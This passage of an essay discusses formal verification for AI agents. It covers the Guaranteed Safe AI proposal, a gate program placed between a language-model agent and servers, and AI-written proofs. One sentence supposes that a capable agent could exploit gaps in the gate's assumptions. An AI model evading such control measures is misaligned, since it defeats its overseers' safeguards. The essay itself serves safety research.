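Antonelli and colleagues leave model checking for their logic to future work. Since every series is finite, trying all continuations would always give the answer, but 100 steps with two possible outcomes each already allow about 10³⁰ continuations. Antonelli and colleagues also describe Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic, a logic from 2025 with an operator for requiring that a condition hold for a minimum total time within a window, as in "no outage on at least 99 of the next 100 steps."

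### The missing model

All these verdicts depend on the four-state model being correct. An agent based on a language model does not come with such a model. In a narrow sense the agent is also finite, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, it has 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, which is too many even for an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states. The agent also acts on servers, colleagues and customers, whose reactions are not part of its program.

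*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for supplying the missing model. It proposes requiring developers of dangerous AI systems to provide a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, the paper accepts an estimate of such a bound that becomes more reliable with more computing time.

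Dalrymple and colleagues' case against relying on tests applies particularly to cumulative harm. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. The longer the period a guarantee covers, the more conditions will change, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that using powerful AI will itself change them.

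Their approach demands a lot of the world model, which should include all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what can happen. They concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them. This difficulty is not a great obstacle for outages, but for an agent that gives advice or negotiates contracts, assigning a number to the harm of each step may be the hardest part of the work, and none of the decidability results help with it.

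Overestimating is also safe only for some requirements. A model with extra arrows has extra runs, so if every run in the model meets a limit, every real run does too. But an added arrow can be the only reason that "recovery always remains possible" is true in the model. In the model of the server agent, a repair can follow any outage. If a real outage can lock the agent out of the servers, then AG EF answered holds in the model and fails in reality. For a controller, the model can safely give the environment too many choices, but giving the agent too many is unsafe.

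A more modest use of the theorems leaves the language model out of the finite model. Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee for an agent together with the hardware and software around it. The company could let the language model propose any action and place a small program, a gate, between it and the servers. The gate lets an untested change through only if there were none in the last 99 steps, and it starts as though an untested change had just been made. It needs 100 memory values. The gate can also enforce a deadline by blocking everything except repairs once an incident has waited 49 steps, but if the agent then does nothing, someone else must make the repair.

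With this gate, any 100 consecutive steps contain at most one outage, whatever the language model proposes. The guarantee holds even though the model can't be analysed, but it assumes that tested changes never cause outages, that the gate can distinguish real tests from fake ones, and that the agent has no other access to the servers. A capable agent might find cases where these assumptions fail.

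Sceptics of formal methods for AI-written software make the same point. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how a developer at Anthropic used the model Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of a software kit for agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. They accept that the bugs were real. But a proof covers only its own model and specification, and they argue that choosing these has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026), who teaches the specification language TLA+, calls it nonsense that formal methods will solve the problems of agent-written software once and for all. A correct design does not guarantee correct code, and some properties cannot be written in TLA+. Its formulas describe single runs, as LTL formulas do, so they have no direct counterpart to AG EF.

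These objections do not refute the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues, who list the world model and the specification among their main technical challenges. They do suggest that most of the effort would go into checking assumptions rather than writing formulas. The server agent's formulas fit into a table, but establishing that untested changes are the only cause of outages could take an engineering team months.

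### Proofs for individual programs

Even outside the decidable logics, an engineer can look for a proof about one particular system. Suppose a two-counter machine tries all positive whole numbers a, b, c and all n above 2, and halts if it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. In the corresponding finite system, EG (match and not halted) is true exactly if Fermat's Last Theorem is true. No algorithm can decide every question of this form, but Andrew Wiles settled this one in 1995 by proving the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

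AI has made the same approach practical for software. Whether a program can crash is undecidable in general, and experts used to need years to prove that a particular program cannot. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker, a small program that has itself been verified, rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

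The theorems described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover 239 entry points that existing tests use, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within these limits, the programs exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Capping the input size is the same kind of rewrite as fixing a horizon for the server agent. It makes the number of cases finite, but there are still more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so only a proof can cover them all.

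Proof search will also fail on some true statements, however good the AI becomes. If a reliable proof system could prove that a machine runs forever whenever this is true, we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. We would run any given machine while searching through all proofs, and eventually either the machine would halt or we would find a proof that it never does. An engineer whose specification lies outside the decidable logics therefore has to plan for agents that are neither proved safe nor refuted, and treat an agent without a proof as not having passed.

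*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. In the server agent, the gate is the natural part to verify because it is short and its specification fits on one line. A proof about the gate's compiled code would answer Wayne's objection that a correct design can have faulty code. The company still has to watch the servers to find out whether a tested change can take one down.
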